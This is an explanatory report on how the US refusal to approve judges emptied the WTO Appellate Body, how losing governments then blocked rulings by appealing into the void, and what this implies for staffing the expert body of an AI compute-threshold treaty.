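# The paralysis of the WTO Appellate Body and what it implies for an AI treaty that decides by consensus

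## How the WTO takes decisions on disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the treaties that govern trade among most of the world's countries. It opened in 1995, replacing a looser arrangement based on the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and now has 166 members. Each has promised, among other things, to keep its customs duties under agreed ceilings and not to favour one member's goods over another's. A member that believes another has broken such a promise can bring a complaint in Geneva. For almost 25 years, the losing side could appeal the first ruling to a standing court of seven, the Appellate Body. That court stopped working in December 2019 because one member, the United States, would not agree to fill its seats. A treaty that limited the training of AI models would need its own experts, and its drafters would have to decide whether a single government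 could block their appointment.

WTO members set the rules for disputes in 1994 in the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU). Under the DSU, all members meet as the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB). The DSB sets up panels, usually of three people, which hear a case first. It adopts their reports, monitors whether the losing government complies, and authorises retaliation if it does not. It also appoints the judges of the Appellate Body.

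### Two kinds of consensus

The general rule, in Article 2.4 of the DSU, is that where the DSB has a decision to take, "it shall do so by consensus". A footnote defines consensus as no member present at the meeting formally objecting to the proposed decision. This is positive consensus, which is a weaker requirement than unanimity because no member has to say yes. A decision can pass when some members are absent or keep their doubts to themselves, but a single formal objection at the meeting blocks it, however many members are in favour.

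For a few decisions, the DSU reverses the usual rule. The DSB must set up the panel, adopt the report or authorise the retaliation unless it "decides by consensus" not to. Lawyers call this negative consensus, or reverse consensus. The footnote's definition still applies, but the proposal on which everyone must agree is now a proposal to reject, so a single objection is enough for a report to be adopted. Blocking a decision takes only one of the members present under positive consensus, but all of them under negative consensus. Those members normally include the government that brought the complaint or won the ruling, which would have to help reject its own case, so in practice the decision is automatic.

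### The losing party's veto under GATT

Negative consensus was a response to a defect in the older system. Gu (2025) explains in *Remodel the World Trade Organization* that under GATT, any contracting party (GATT's term for a member) could block the adoption of a panel report. The losing government had the most reason to do so, and a blocked report had no legal force even if the three panelists had sided with the complainant. *Introduction: Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* reports that setting up a panel also required a positive consensus, so the accused government could stop a case before anyone heard it.

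The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, defended the veto in the GATT years. It conceded that letting a government judge its own case might seem illogical, but thought it equally illogical to let a panel's reading of the treaty impose obligations that the government had never accepted. Gu argues that panels kept close to the words of the treaty because the losing government could block a report, and that once adoption became automatic, panels and the Appellate Body could read the treaty more freely. He does not test this explanation against a count of rulings, but it suggests that the veto restrained panels as well as protecting losing governments.

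The negotiators who created the WTO sided with complainants. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) lists what they added to the GATT procedure: an automatic right to a tribunal, rulings that automatically bind the parties, appellate review, and an automatic right to retaliate against a government that does not comply. Article 3.9 of the DSU also preserves a separate route for the members to decide together what the treaties mean, though Gu observes that they have rarely used it. With its veto gone, a losing government was therefore left mainly with the right to appeal.

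### Brazil's complaint against the United States

A dispute that Brazil began in July 2026 (DS646) illustrates the rules. The United States had imposed two additional duties on Brazilian goods, each with exemptions, after investigations under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to penalise foreign trade practices it considers unfair. Raja (2026), in *Trade*, reports from Brazil's filing that a 25% duty took effect on 22 July, after an inquiry into matters ranging from electronic payments to ethanol and illegal deforestation. A further 12.5% followed on 24 July, on the ground that Brazil had failed to ban imports made with forced labour. Figures from Brazil's trade ministry, reported in Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026), suggest that the duties cover about $9.3 billion of the $40.4 billion that Brazil sold to the United States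 in 2024, and that $6.6 billion of this is subject to both.

Brazil claims that the duties break GATT because they single out Brazilian goods and exceed the ceilings the United States agreed to. It also claims that they break the DSU because the United States decided for itself that Brazil was at fault when it should have brought its own complaint.

The first stage is consultation, which needs no decision by the DSB. The accused government has ten days to reply and 30 days to begin talks. If it misses either deadline, the complainant can request a panel immediately. If talks fail, the complainant can request one 60 days after the accused government received the complaint. Brazil filed its complaint against the United States on 27 July, and the two delegations met on 25 September without result, according to Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026).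 The accused government has one small veto at this stage, over who else may join the talks. China asked to join in August, and the United States refused in September.

Brazil then asked for a panel, and the DSB considered its request on 24 November. The WTO's meeting summary, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), records that the United States regretted the request and could not agree to it. This objection blocked the request at that meeting. The DSB took note of the statements and agreed to return to the matter if Brazil wished.

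One objection worked in November but cannot work a second time because of the timing set by Article 6.1. The DSB must establish a panel "at the latest" at the meeting after the one where the request first appears on the agenda, unless it decides by consensus at that later meeting not to. At the first meeting, the DSB may establish a panel but does not have to, so the general rule of Article 2.4 applies and a single objection is enough to block it. Cato Institute (2019) treats this right to block at the first meeting as an ordinary step in the timetable of a dispute.

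The DSB next meets on 17 December. If Brazil renews its request then, the United States can object again but cannot block the panel. The DSB can reject the panel only if no member present objects to rejecting it, and Brazil will be there to object. The United States gained 23 days by blocking the first request. The delay could have been shorter, since a footnote to Article 6.1 entitles a complainant to a special meeting within 15 days of asking, with at least ten days' notice.

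The United States also could not stall by disputing who sits on the panel. The WTO Secretariat proposes names, and the parties may oppose them only for "compelling reasons". If the parties have not agreed within 20 days of the panel's establishment, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose the panelists, and the members must learn the result within ten days of that request. The Director-General then acts as an appointing authority, the legal term for a named person or office that fills a seat when the parties fail to agree.

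A panel generally has six months to finish its report, though the Cato Institute notes that disputes have long exceeded many of the DSU's time limits. After the report is circulated to members, Article 16.4 gives the DSB 60 days to adopt it, again under negative consensus. A single member cannot have the report rejected, but members can agree to delay its adoption. At the November meeting, the DSB agreed to a request from China and Türkiye to delay adopting a report circulated on 28 July, while the two countries try to settle their dispute over electric vehicles.

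Article 16.4 gives a losing party one way to hold up adoption by itself, which is to appeal. The DSB may not consider the panel report while an appeal is pending, so the procedure depends on an Appellate Body that can finish the appeal. The drafters meant the delay to be short. An appeal covers only questions of law, and the DSU normally gives the Appellate Body 60 days, and at most 90, to uphold, modify or reverse the panel's decision. Under Article 17.14, the DSB then adopts the Appellate Body's report within 30 days, again unless it decides by consensus not to, and the parties must accept the result unconditionally.

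If Brazil won and an adopted report found the duties illegal, the United States would have a "reasonable period" to withdraw them. If the two governments could not agree on its length, an arbitrator would set it, with 15 months as the guideline maximum. If the duties were still in place at the end, Brazil could negotiate for compensation. If 20 days of talks produced none, it could ask the DSB for permission to suspend trade concessions, for instance by raising duties on American goods. Article 22.6 applies negative consensus here too, so the DSB must grant the request within 30 days of the end of the reasonable period unless everyone agrees to refuse. The United States could dispute the amount, since retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. The original panel, or an arbitrator appointed by the Director-General, would then have 60 days to decide, and there could be no second arbitration.

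From the second request for a panel onwards, the accused government cannot defeat the complaint in the DSB by its objection alone. It can still delay, argue about amounts, or keep its duties and suffer the retaliation.

### How the judges get their seats

The appointment of the judges follows the other rule. Article 17.1 provides for an Appellate Body of seven, three of whom hear any one case. Under Article 17.2 the DSB "shall appoint" them for four years, it may reappoint each of them once, and it is to fill vacancies "as they arise". The wording is as mandatory as that of Article 6.1. What is missing is the clause that begins with "unless". Article 17.2 sets no special decision rule, so the DSB falls back on Article 2.4, and one formal objection is enough to leave a seat empty. (Whether members could escape this by voting under the WTO's founding treaty is a separate dispute among lawyers.)

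The fixed terms make that objection far more powerful than a veto over a single report. If a government starts refusing every appointment when all seven seats are full, it can also refuse reappointments, because the DSB decides those too. Each judge leaves when the current term ends, and within four years at most nobody remains. The court stops hearing new appeals sooner, when the fifth judge leaves, because each appeal needs a bench of three. The objecting government only has to repeat its objection as the terms run out, without having to win a vote, persuade an ally or break off a case.

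Both rules applied at the meeting of 24 November. Besides Brazil's request, the DSB considered a proposal to start choosing new judges, which Colombia introduced on behalf of 132 members. The United States did not support the proposal, and it failed for the 102nd time. Colombia replied that the DSU obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise. That may well be the right reading of Article 17.2, but the DSU attaches no consequence to leaving them unfilled. The United States also objected to Brazil's request, but that objection will lapse as soon as Brazil repeats the request, whereas its objection to choosing new judges can stand indefinitely.

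The drafters may have deliberately left negative consensus out of Article 17.2. The rule suits decisions about something that already exists, such as a report that a member wants adopted. An appointment first requires someone to choose a candidate, and if one member's support were enough to approve that candidate, any member could seat its own over the objections of all the rest. An appointing authority avoids this problem. The DSU gives the Director-General that role for panelists, for the arbitrator who sets the time for compliance, and for the arbitrator who sets the amount of retaliation, but it has no such fallback for the Appellate Body.

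### Compute thresholds and the experts behind them

The same choice would arise in an AI treaty that relied on a compute threshold. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a compute threshold is a limit on that number above which duties or bans apply. A treaty might, for example, oblige governments to inspect any training run of more than 10^25 FLOP. Although that figure is precise, applying it requires expert judgement. An outsider cannot determine the count from a finished model, so inspectors need a method for checking what a developer reports. Someone must decide what belongs in the count, such as later rounds of training or the computing used to produce training data. The threshold also needs revising, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. A threshold regime,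 meaning the treaty or law together with the bodies that measure, verify and revise its threshold, would therefore need a body of technical experts to do this work or advise on it, and its text would have to provide for what happens when governments cannot agree on who those experts should be.

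## How the seats were emptied, 2016 to 2026

For two decades, WTO members filled the Appellate Body under the same consensus rule that later left its seats empty. The roster of judges shows that the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) appointed 27 people between 1995 and 2016 and gave 19 of them a second term. Each of these 46 decisions required positive consensus, so one formal objection could have blocked it. In March 2013, when Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández of Mexico was up for reappointment, the DSB's chair told members that a second term "was not automatic" and required a formal decision, which they then took. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) later quoted this exchange in its *U.S. Statements at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2017).

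WTO members were sometimes late to agree on appointments. *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019) mentions two earlier American blocks, in 2011 and 2014. One seat also stood empty from 2013, when David Unterhalter of South Africa left, until 2014, when Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing of Mauritius joined. But WTO members eventually filled every seat, and at the end of 2016 the Appellate Body had all seven judges.

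### The refusal of Seung Wha Chang

By then the United States had already refused a second term to one sitting judge, Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, who had joined the court in 2012 and whose first term ended on 31 May 2016. *US set to oust Korean judge from WTO appellate body* (Choi, 2016) reports that the Obama administration told other members in May that it could not support his reappointment. It repeated this at the DSB meeting of 23 May, complaining of "abstract discussions" in rulings that, in its view, went beyond the court's mandate. No other member openly took its side, according to *US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB* (Raja, 2016). But reappointment required positive consensus, so one objection was enough, and Chang left when his term ended. Law360's *US Is Correct In Blocking WTO Appellate Body Appointment* (2016), which defends the American decision, says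 that no judge who sought a second term had been refused one before.

Yuejiao Zhang of China finished her second and last term at the same time, so the court fell to five members for six months. In November 2016 the DSB appointed Hyun Chong Kim of South Korea and Hong Zhao of China, and the United States, still under Obama, did not object. The Congressional Research Service's *The WTO's Appellate Body Loses Its Quorum* (2019) counts Chang's seat as filled from then on. The Obama administration had vetoed Chang's reappointment but then let the other WTO members choose a replacement.

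### From one judge to every seat

When the first Trump administration took office in January 2017, two Appellate Body members were due to leave that year. Ramírez-Hernández's second term ended on 30 June, and that of Peter Van den Bossche of Belgium on 11 December. Neither could serve a third, and choosing their successors was on the DSB's agenda from February.

Members first disagreed about how many selections to start. The European Union wanted to launch two at once, one for each judge's seat. Seven Latin American countries wanted to begin with Ramírez-Hernández's seat, which was already empty when the DSB met on 20 July 2017. *Deadlock persists on selection process for new AB members* (Raja, 2017) reports that the United States was ready to accept the Latin American draft at that meeting, but would not agree to start replacing Van den Bossche, who still had almost five months to serve.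 The EU saw no reason to single out one seat, Japan would have accepted either draft, and the meeting ended without a decision. The United States was not yet refusing every selection, and the disagreement over whether to fill one seat or two was part of the reason neither process began.

On 1 August Kim resigned to become South Korea's trade minister. His resignation took effect at once, although the Appellate Body's procedures provide for 90 days' notice. On 31 August the United States turned down both the EU draft and the Latin American one. It objected that Ramírez-Hernández was still finishing appeals after his term had expired, and that the DSB should first decide how to deal with reports from people who were no longer judges. But he had been doing the same thing on 20 July, with three appeals in hand, when the United States was willing to start replacing him, so the practice cannot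 explain the change in its position. Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO Appellate Body to lose its final member on Monday* dates the block to mid-2017, and 31 August is the first meeting at which it clearly covered every seat.

The EU and the Latin American group soon aligned their drafts. By the meeting of 29 September both wanted to fill all three seats at once, and the United States refused again. Raja (2017), in *US again blocks AB selection process from going forward*, records a second argument at that meeting, over a report on Indonesian fatty alcohols. Three judges had heard the appeal, but by the time the report reached members, Kim had resigned and Ramírez-Hernández's term had ended. The United States argued that this was no longer an Appellate Body report in the sense of the DSU, which would mean that negative consensus did not apply and any member could block the report's adoption. It still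 agreed to adopt the report because both parties wanted it. The EU, Canada, Brazil and Japan rejected the reasoning. If they had accepted it, the empty seats would have weakened the automatic adoption of rulings while the Appellate Body was still working.

Mexico presented the first joint proposal on 22 November 2017 on behalf of 52 members. Raja (2017), in *US rejects proposal by 52 WTO members on AB selection*, reproduces the text, which would have started three selection processes and set up a committee of the Director-General and the chairs of five WTO bodies. The sponsors did not put forward any candidates. Governments would have nominated them by 22 December, and the committee would then have recommended names to the DSB. The United States refused to let the selection processes start, so it has never had to say which candidates it would accept, and the other members have had no candidate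 to jointly support.

Some members doubted that this first step needed a decision. Mexico had argued in July that the DSU already obliged members to fill the seat, so the chair could go ahead with the consultations. In September the Dominican Republic and Ecuador also wanted the chair to start the process himself. The chair, Junichi Ihara of Japan, kept looking for a consensus. If he had started the process, the United States could still have objected at the end, when the DSB had to appoint the people selected, but it would have had to object to named candidates.

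### Three judges, then one, then none

Van den Bossche left on 11 December 2017, which brought the court down to four judges. Servansing's first term was the next to end, on 30 September 2018. That August, the United States announced that it would not support his reappointment, and that this was "no reflection on any one individual". Two years earlier it had objected to Chang's own rulings, but its complaints were now about the court as a whole, and good service could not have saved a judge's seat. From 1 October the court had three judges, its quorum (the smallest number that can hear an appeal), so every new appeal needed all of them.

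Two of the three, Ujal Singh Bhatia of India and Thomas Graham of the United States, were due to finish their second terms on 10 December 2019. From June 2019 the sponsors' proposal included these two seats, bringing the total to six. The United States rejected it in August and again in the autumn, although an American held one of the seats. On 11 December only Zhao remained, and the court could take no new appeals. Her first term ended on 30 November 2020, as Stewart (2020) confirms in *Farewell Remarks of WTO AB Member Prof. Dr. Hong Zhao*. She could have served a second term under the DSU, but the DSB never agreed to one.

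| Judge | Last day in office | Why the seat fell open | What the United States blocked | Judges left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seung Wha Chang (South Korea) | 31 May 2016 | End of first term | His reappointment; the DSB filled the seat in November 2016 | 5 |
| Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández (Mexico) | 30 June 2017 | End of second term | Selection of a successor, from August 2017 | 6 |
| Hyun Chong Kim (South Korea) | 1 August 2017 (date of resignation) | Resignation | Selection of a successor | 5 |
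| Peter Van den Bossche (Belgium) | 11 December 2017 | End of second term | Selection of a successor | 4 |
| Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing (Mauritius) | 30 September 2018 | End of first term | His reappointment, then selection of a successor | 3 |
| Ujal Singh Bhatia (India) | 10 December 2019 | End of second term | Selection of a successor | 1 |
| Thomas Graham (United States) | 10 December 2019 | End of second term | Selection of a successor | 1 |
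| Hong Zhao (China) | 30 November 2020 | End of first term | Selection of a successor | 0 |

(The count in the first row includes Zhang's departure. It rises to seven in December 2016 with the arrival of Kim and Zhao.)

Few of these departures depended on the United States refusing a judge a second term. Of the seven judges who left from 2017 onwards, four had served the maximum of two terms and one resigned. Only Servansing and Zhao could have stayed. If the United States had let both of them serve second terms and had blocked only the selection of new judges, the court would have had two judges on 11 December 2019, one short of a quorum. It would also have had two, Zhao and Ramírez-Hernández's successor, if members had agreed on the Latin American draft in July 2017 and then filled no other seat. Keeping the court open past 2019 required at least two more judges than it had, and every member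 present had to agree to each one.

### Why blocking empties a fixed-term body

A consensus rule protects the existing text when members are deciding whether to change it. In December 2018 the EU, China, Canada, Mexico and others proposed five amendments to the DSU to address American complaints. One would have let a departing judge finish an appeal after its hearing. Another would have let the parties extend the 90-day limit on appeals. The United States replied that the amendments would not effectively address its concerns, and the DSU stayed as it was.

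*US continues to block AB appointments* (Raja, 2018) reports that on 21 November, three weeks before that proposal, the United States had also blocked a request from 71 members to fill four seats. Both proposals failed because one member withheld its agreement. Their effects differed because a blocked amendment leaves the existing rule in force, while a blocked appointment leaves a seat empty once the sitting judge's fixed term ends. Article 17.2 has no clause that keeps judges in place until a successor arrives. The court's working procedures let a departed judge finish appeals already under way, but not take on new ones.

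A consensus rule usually puts the burden on those who want change, but here it fell on the members who wanted the court to carry on as before. They had to win a new consensus each time a judge's term ran out. The United States wanted a large change in how the court behaved. It could not rewrite the DSU by itself, because other members could block its amendments just as it blocked theirs. But it could empty the court without an amendment, by refusing appointments until the judges' terms ended.

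How quickly blocked appointments empty a court depends on when its judges' terms end. The United States first refused every selection on 31 August 2017. The court lost its quorum a little over 27 months later and its last judge after 39 months. The drafters had deliberately staggered the terms so that the seats would not all fall open together. Under Article 17.2, three of the first seven judges, chosen by lot, served only two years. Staggered terms protect a court against losing its experience all at once, and they gave the other WTO members more than two years of warning. They also meant that each refusal in 2017 and 2018 left only one or two more seats empty while the court went on hearing appeals, so the United States never had to propose closing it at a single meeting.

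The consensus rule also makes the empty seats hard to fill. Members must agree by consensus to start the selections and again to appoint the judges, and any member can object at either stage. A new government in Washington would have to drop the US objection and accept particular judges before the court could reopen.

### The count of refusals

The Biden administration, which took office less than two months after Zhao left, continued to object to appointments. It tied them to wider talks on reforming dispute settlement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. The joint proposal failed for the 53rd time in April 2022, according to a WTO release quoted in WITA's *WTO Reform and the 12th Ministerial Conference*, and for the 57th that August. Trump's second administration has continued the refusals. Knolle, writing for Reuters,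 reported the 91st in autumn 2025, and McLoone (2026) reported the 100th on 25 September 2026. McLoone calls this a six-year blockade, which is roughly how long the court has had no judges, but the refusals go back nine years, through three administrations of both parties.

The running total of refusals probably starts before the first joint proposal. Mexico told the DSB in November 2017 that the latest draft was already the seventh in a row, and Agence Europe's *Remuneration structure of judges is responsible for long delays in Appellate Body* numbers the refusal of 22 November 2019 as the 29th. Over the next seven years the total rose by 73 to 102, or between ten and eleven a year. At that pace, the November 2017 refusal would have been about the eighth, close to Mexico's figure. If the total includes the separate drafts of early 2017, the joint proposal has failed about 96 times rather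 than 102, and the total also covers the July meeting at which the United States was willing to fill one seat.

The WTO's (2017) agenda for the November meeting lists only 23 sponsors. South Korea joined at the meeting, and the total reaches 52 if the EU and each of its 28 member states at the time are counted separately, as they are in the WTO's membership. Support then grew quickly while the Appellate Body was running out of judges, reaching 117 sponsors by November 2019 according to SVIR/SSDI's *117 WTO Members reiterate joint call to launch selection process*, or 116 according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear New Appeals* (2020). Growth has been slow since. Third World Network reported 130 in July 2023, when Laos joined, and there are now 132, or about four in five WTO members. The added sponsors brought the proposal no nearer to passing, because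 it still faced one objection, as it had with 52 sponsors.

Members' positions have barely changed since September 2017, when many wanted the DSB to start the selections while it discussed the American concerns separately. When the proposal to start the selections came up for the 102nd time, on 24 November 2026, Colombia argued on behalf of its 132 sponsors that talks about reform should not stop the Appellate Body from working. According to the WTO's summary, the United States replied that it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body while those talks were under way. More than 25 other members then spoke in favour of the proposal. The sponsors could bring it back for a 103rd time when the DSB meets on 17 December.

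## What happened to disputes when appeals could not be heard

After the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, governments could still file WTO complaints, and panels still heard them and wrote reports. The trade lawyer Nicolas Lamp explained in BRINK's *What Just Happened at the WTO* that the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) would still adopt those reports automatically unless someone appealed. But an appeal that could not be heard stopped the ruling from taking effect.

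### How an appeal blocks a ruling

Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the Dispute Settlement Body may not consider an appealed panel report for adoption "until after completion of the appeal". Without judges, nobody can complete the appeal, so adoption is delayed indefinitely.

A government that loses before a panel can therefore escape the ruling by sending the DSB a notice of appeal within the 60 days allowed for adoption. It needs nobody's consent, and there are no judges to dismiss a weak appeal. The negative consensus rule would otherwise have ensured the report's adoption, but the DSB cannot consider a report that is under appeal. The 90-day limit for deciding appeals passes without consequence. Without an adopted ruling, the loser has no deadline for compliance, and the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

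Trade lawyers call an appeal to the empty Appellate Body an "appeal into the void". *WTO dispute settlement update* (Freshfields, 2023) describes it as in effect a veto over any unfavourable panel report, which negative consensus was meant to abolish. This veto is narrower than the one losing governments had under GATT, because the accused government can no longer stop the DSB from setting up a panel, so the complainant at least gets a public ruling. But it is also easier to use. Under GATT the loser had to object openly each time the report came up for adoption, whereas a single notice of appeal now blocks adoption for as long as the Appellate Body has no members.

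Formally, the appeal only suspends adoption of the panel's report. If WTO members ever appointed new judges to the Appellate Body, these appeals would still be pending.

### China's complaint about American tariffs

The best-known case is DS543, China's complaint against the first Trump administration's tariffs. It closely resembles the complaint that Brazil filed in July 2026. Both challenge duties that the United States imposed under Section 301, and USTR's *Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* lists much the same claims under GATT and the DSU.

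China asked for consultations on 4 April 2018 and for a panel that December. The European Commission's *WT/DS543* records that the DSB deferred the request when it first came up and set up the panel at a later meeting, on 28 January 2019, as Article 6.1 requires. The United States had published its tariffs in four lists. DS543 covered two of them, including an increase from 10% to 25% on the third list (Congressional Research Service, 2021). China challenged the other lists in separate complaints.

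The panel ruled for China in September 2020. The United States had argued that the duties protected public morals, which GATT allows as a reason for breaking its other rules, but the panel was not convinced. The South China Morning Post valued the goods covered by the ruling at $234 billion.

On 26 October the United States appealed. Its notice, which the WTO circulated the next day as *United States* (2020), is one page long. Hong Zhao was then the only judge left on the Appellate Body, and an appeal needed three. China accused the United States of causing the paralysis and then taking advantage of it.

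More than six years later, USTR's page still lists the dispute as pending. Do (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business* that the Biden administration kept the duties too, and that Washington could justify this by pointing out that the WTO had issued no final ruling. China had announced its own duties during the tariff war without waiting for a final ruling, including a round on $75 billion of American goods. The appeal denied China an adopted ruling, and with it the chance to retaliate with the WTO's permission and within limits set by an arbitrator.

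Brazil's complaint could end in the same way. If a panel rules against the duties, the United States can appeal and keep them.

China has since used the same device. In September 2023 it appealed a panel ruling against its extra duties on American products (DS558), five weeks after the panel's report came out (WTO 2023). It had earlier appealed in a case that it had brought and lost, over American import limits on solar panels. Bloomberg's *China ‘regrets’ WTO Appellate Body cannot hear its appeal* reports that China regretted that there was no court to hear that appeal. A complainant gains less from such an appeal than a losing defendant does, since the measure it complained about stays in force. But the appeal prevents the DSB from adopting a report that declares the measure legal.

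### The EU's complaint about Indonesian nickel

Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore, which is used to make stainless steel, and required companies to refine the ore in Indonesia. The EU asked for consultations on 22 November 2019, less than three weeks before the Appellate Body lost its quorum. When the EU asked for a panel in January 2021, the Appellate Body had no judges, so the EU knew that Indonesia, if it lost, could appeal to a body that was unable to hear the case.

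The panel circulated its report on 30 November 2022 and, according to the European Commission's *WTO panel rules against Indonesia's export limitations on raw materials*, upheld every EU claim. It found that both the ban and the refining requirement broke GATT's rule against export restrictions, and it rejected Indonesia's defence that they fell under an exception for temporary measures against critical shortages.

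Before Indonesia appealed, its energy minister, Arifin Tasrif, told members of parliament that the ruling did not yet have permanent legal force and that Indonesia had no need to change its rules until the DSB adopted it, according to Tempo's *Indonesia to Lodge Appeal After Losing WTO Dispute on Nickel Export Ban* (2022). The WTO circulated the appeal on 12 December. Its announcement, reproduced in World Trade Scanner's *Indonesia Appeals Panel Report on Nickel Ore Case*, said that no judges were available to hear it. There have been none since, so no adopted ruling requires Indonesia to lift the ban. Indonesia's obligations under GATT still apply, but the EU cannot enforce them through the WTO.

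The EU amended its own law in 2021 so that it could retaliate without the WTO's permission when a losing government appeals to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. In 2023 the European Commission asked companies whether it should use this power in the nickel dispute. If the EU retaliates this way, it decides how much harm it has suffered, rather than an arbitrator.

| Stage | China's complaint against the United States (DS543) | The EU's complaint against Indonesia (DS592) |
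|---|---|---|
| Consultations requested | 4 April 2018 | 22 November 2019 |
| Panel requested | 6 December 2018 | 14 January 2021 |
| Panel established | 28 January 2019 | 22 February 2021 |
| Panel report circulated | 15 September 2020 | 30 November 2022 |
| Notice of appeal circulated | 27 October 2020 | 12 December 2022 |
| Appeal heard | No | No |

(The dates for DS592 up to the panel report come from WTO's *Dispute Settlement DS592* (2019).)

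Indonesia and China both sponsored the joint proposal to fill the court's seats, according to a June 2020 list reproduced in *On the Rocks* (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, 2025). The United States caused the paralysis by blocking appointments. This gave every other government a way to block rulings, and some governments that want the court back have used it. A government can consistently want a working court for everyone and prefer not to be the only one that obeys rulings while there is none.

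### How many rulings are stuck

In September 2026, Jorge Castro, the head of the WTO's legal affairs division, counted 25 appeals into the void, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Such appeals became possible on 11 December 2019 and have averaged a little under four a year, so governments are using them about as often as before. The total is best treated as approximate, because counts are higher when they include the eight appeals already waiting when the Appellate Body lost its quorum.

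Other disputes did end. Castro reported three resolutions and three settlement agreements over the same year, and said that many governments had chosen not to appeal so that disputes could move on to compliance. In March 2026 the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that over the previous two years members had brought 22 new disputes, the DSB had adopted panel reports in five without an appeal, and the parties had resolved another eight themselves (WTO, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). She described a "quiet trend" towards solutions that both sides could accept, which is how the system was meant to work.

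The figures show that a losing government does not always appeal into the void. It may care about its reputation, expect to be the complainant next time, or find the ruling easy to obey. But settlements are harder to interpret than the Director-General suggests. A complainant who knows that the other side can block the ruling has less bargaining power and may accept a poor offer. A count of settlements includes these cases as well as those in which both governments did better than they would have under a ruling.

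The number of new disputes also looks less healthy over a longer period. The WTO numbers complaints in the order they arrive. The EU's nickel complaint in November 2019 was the 592nd in almost 25 years, or about 24 a year. Brazil's complaint in July 2026 was the 646th, which is 54 more in six years and eight months, or about eight a year. The Director-General's figure of 22 in two years, or 11 a year, is above this recent average but less than half the earlier rate.

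The loss of the Appellate Body is probably part of the explanation, since a complaint is worth less when the loser can block the result, but its effect cannot be separated from other causes using these numbers. The pandemic disrupted trade and government business in the same years, and governments have increasingly answered tariffs with tariffs. Some of the recent filings respond to American trade policy. Wolfe and Ungphakorn count three complaints against the United States by the end of March 2025, one from China and two from Canada. The complainants filed them knowing that the United States could block any ruling against it by appealing into the void.

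A simple count also gives each appeal the same weight, although some rulings matter far more than others. In his first term, Trump justified some of his tariffs as a matter of national security. Panels ruled against the United States, which then appealed, so the DSB could not adopt the rulings. Wolfe and Ungphakorn conclude that the United States can ignore such rulings. They add that the empty Appellate Body might make the WTO less of a target, because WTO rulings no longer threaten the Trump administration. If they are right, the disputes that still end normally may mostly be ones that large governments could accept losing.

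Research on the question is still thin. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) catalogues what governments did from 2020 to 2022, separating appeals into the void, appeals to arbitrators, and appeals that a losing government could have made but did not. It also notes that in Russia's complaint against the EU over anti-dumping methods (DS494), both sides appealed the same report to a court that could not hear either appeal. This is good evidence of how governments use the procedure. To find out whether they also break more trade rules, or trade less, because rulings can be blocked, a researcher would need to estimate what they would have done with a working court. The tariff wars of the period make that very hard.

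### Arbitration in place of appeal

Some members have restored a right of appeal among themselves. In March 2020, 16 of them announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which participants send appeals to arbitrators while the Appellate Body cannot hear them.

The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) is based on Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), which lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration and requires them to accept the award as binding. They notify the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) of the award, but the DSB does not have to adopt it, so neither the positive nor the negative consensus rule applies. The DSU's rules on compliance and retaliation then apply to the award much as they would to an adopted report. Because Article 25 requires only the parties' agreement, the MPIA's founders did not need a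 consensus of the whole WTO, and the United States could not stop them.

The MPIA also has to prevent Article 16.4 from applying to a panel report that goes to arbitration. A party that wants to appeal therefore asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before the final report is due to circulate to all members, then files its appeal with the arbitrators, who have 90 days to decide. Because the DSB never receives a panel report that it would have to adopt, the ordinary right of appeal does not arise. If neither party goes to arbitration, the report goes to the DSB as usual, and both have promised in advance not to appeal it to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case.

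Three arbitrators hear each appeal. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that they are drawn at random from a standing pool of ten that the participants set up. The parties therefore cannot hold up a case by disagreeing about who should decide it. An updated pool took effect in June 2025. The United States has no say over who is in the pool because it does not take part in the scheme.

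The MPIA has grown from its original 16 members to 35, counting the EU as one. They include China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. Counting the EU's 27 member states as well, it had 61 members in March 2026, after Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined, and Cambodia became the 62nd in September.

The European Commission says that MPIA participants account for 60.4% of world trade. A participant can count on an appeal only in disputes with another participant, so this figure overstates the trade that the MPIA protects if it includes exports to the United States and other countries outside the arrangement.

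So far the arbitrators have decided two appeals, both in disputes between the EU and another participant. The first concerned Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen chips from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia appealed after losing before the panel, and in December 2022 the arbitrators largely upheld the ruling against it. The second concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. The EU appealed after a panel mostly sided with China, and in July 2025 the arbitrators reversed part of the panel's report.

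The MPIA has had only two appeals in more than six years. Okonjo-Iweala argues that its real success is its members' commitment not to appeal into the void against each other. This is plausible, since a government that has given up the chance to block a ruling has more reason to settle or comply early. But it is hard to verify, because membership is voluntary, and the governments most willing to give up the veto may be the ones least likely to have used it.

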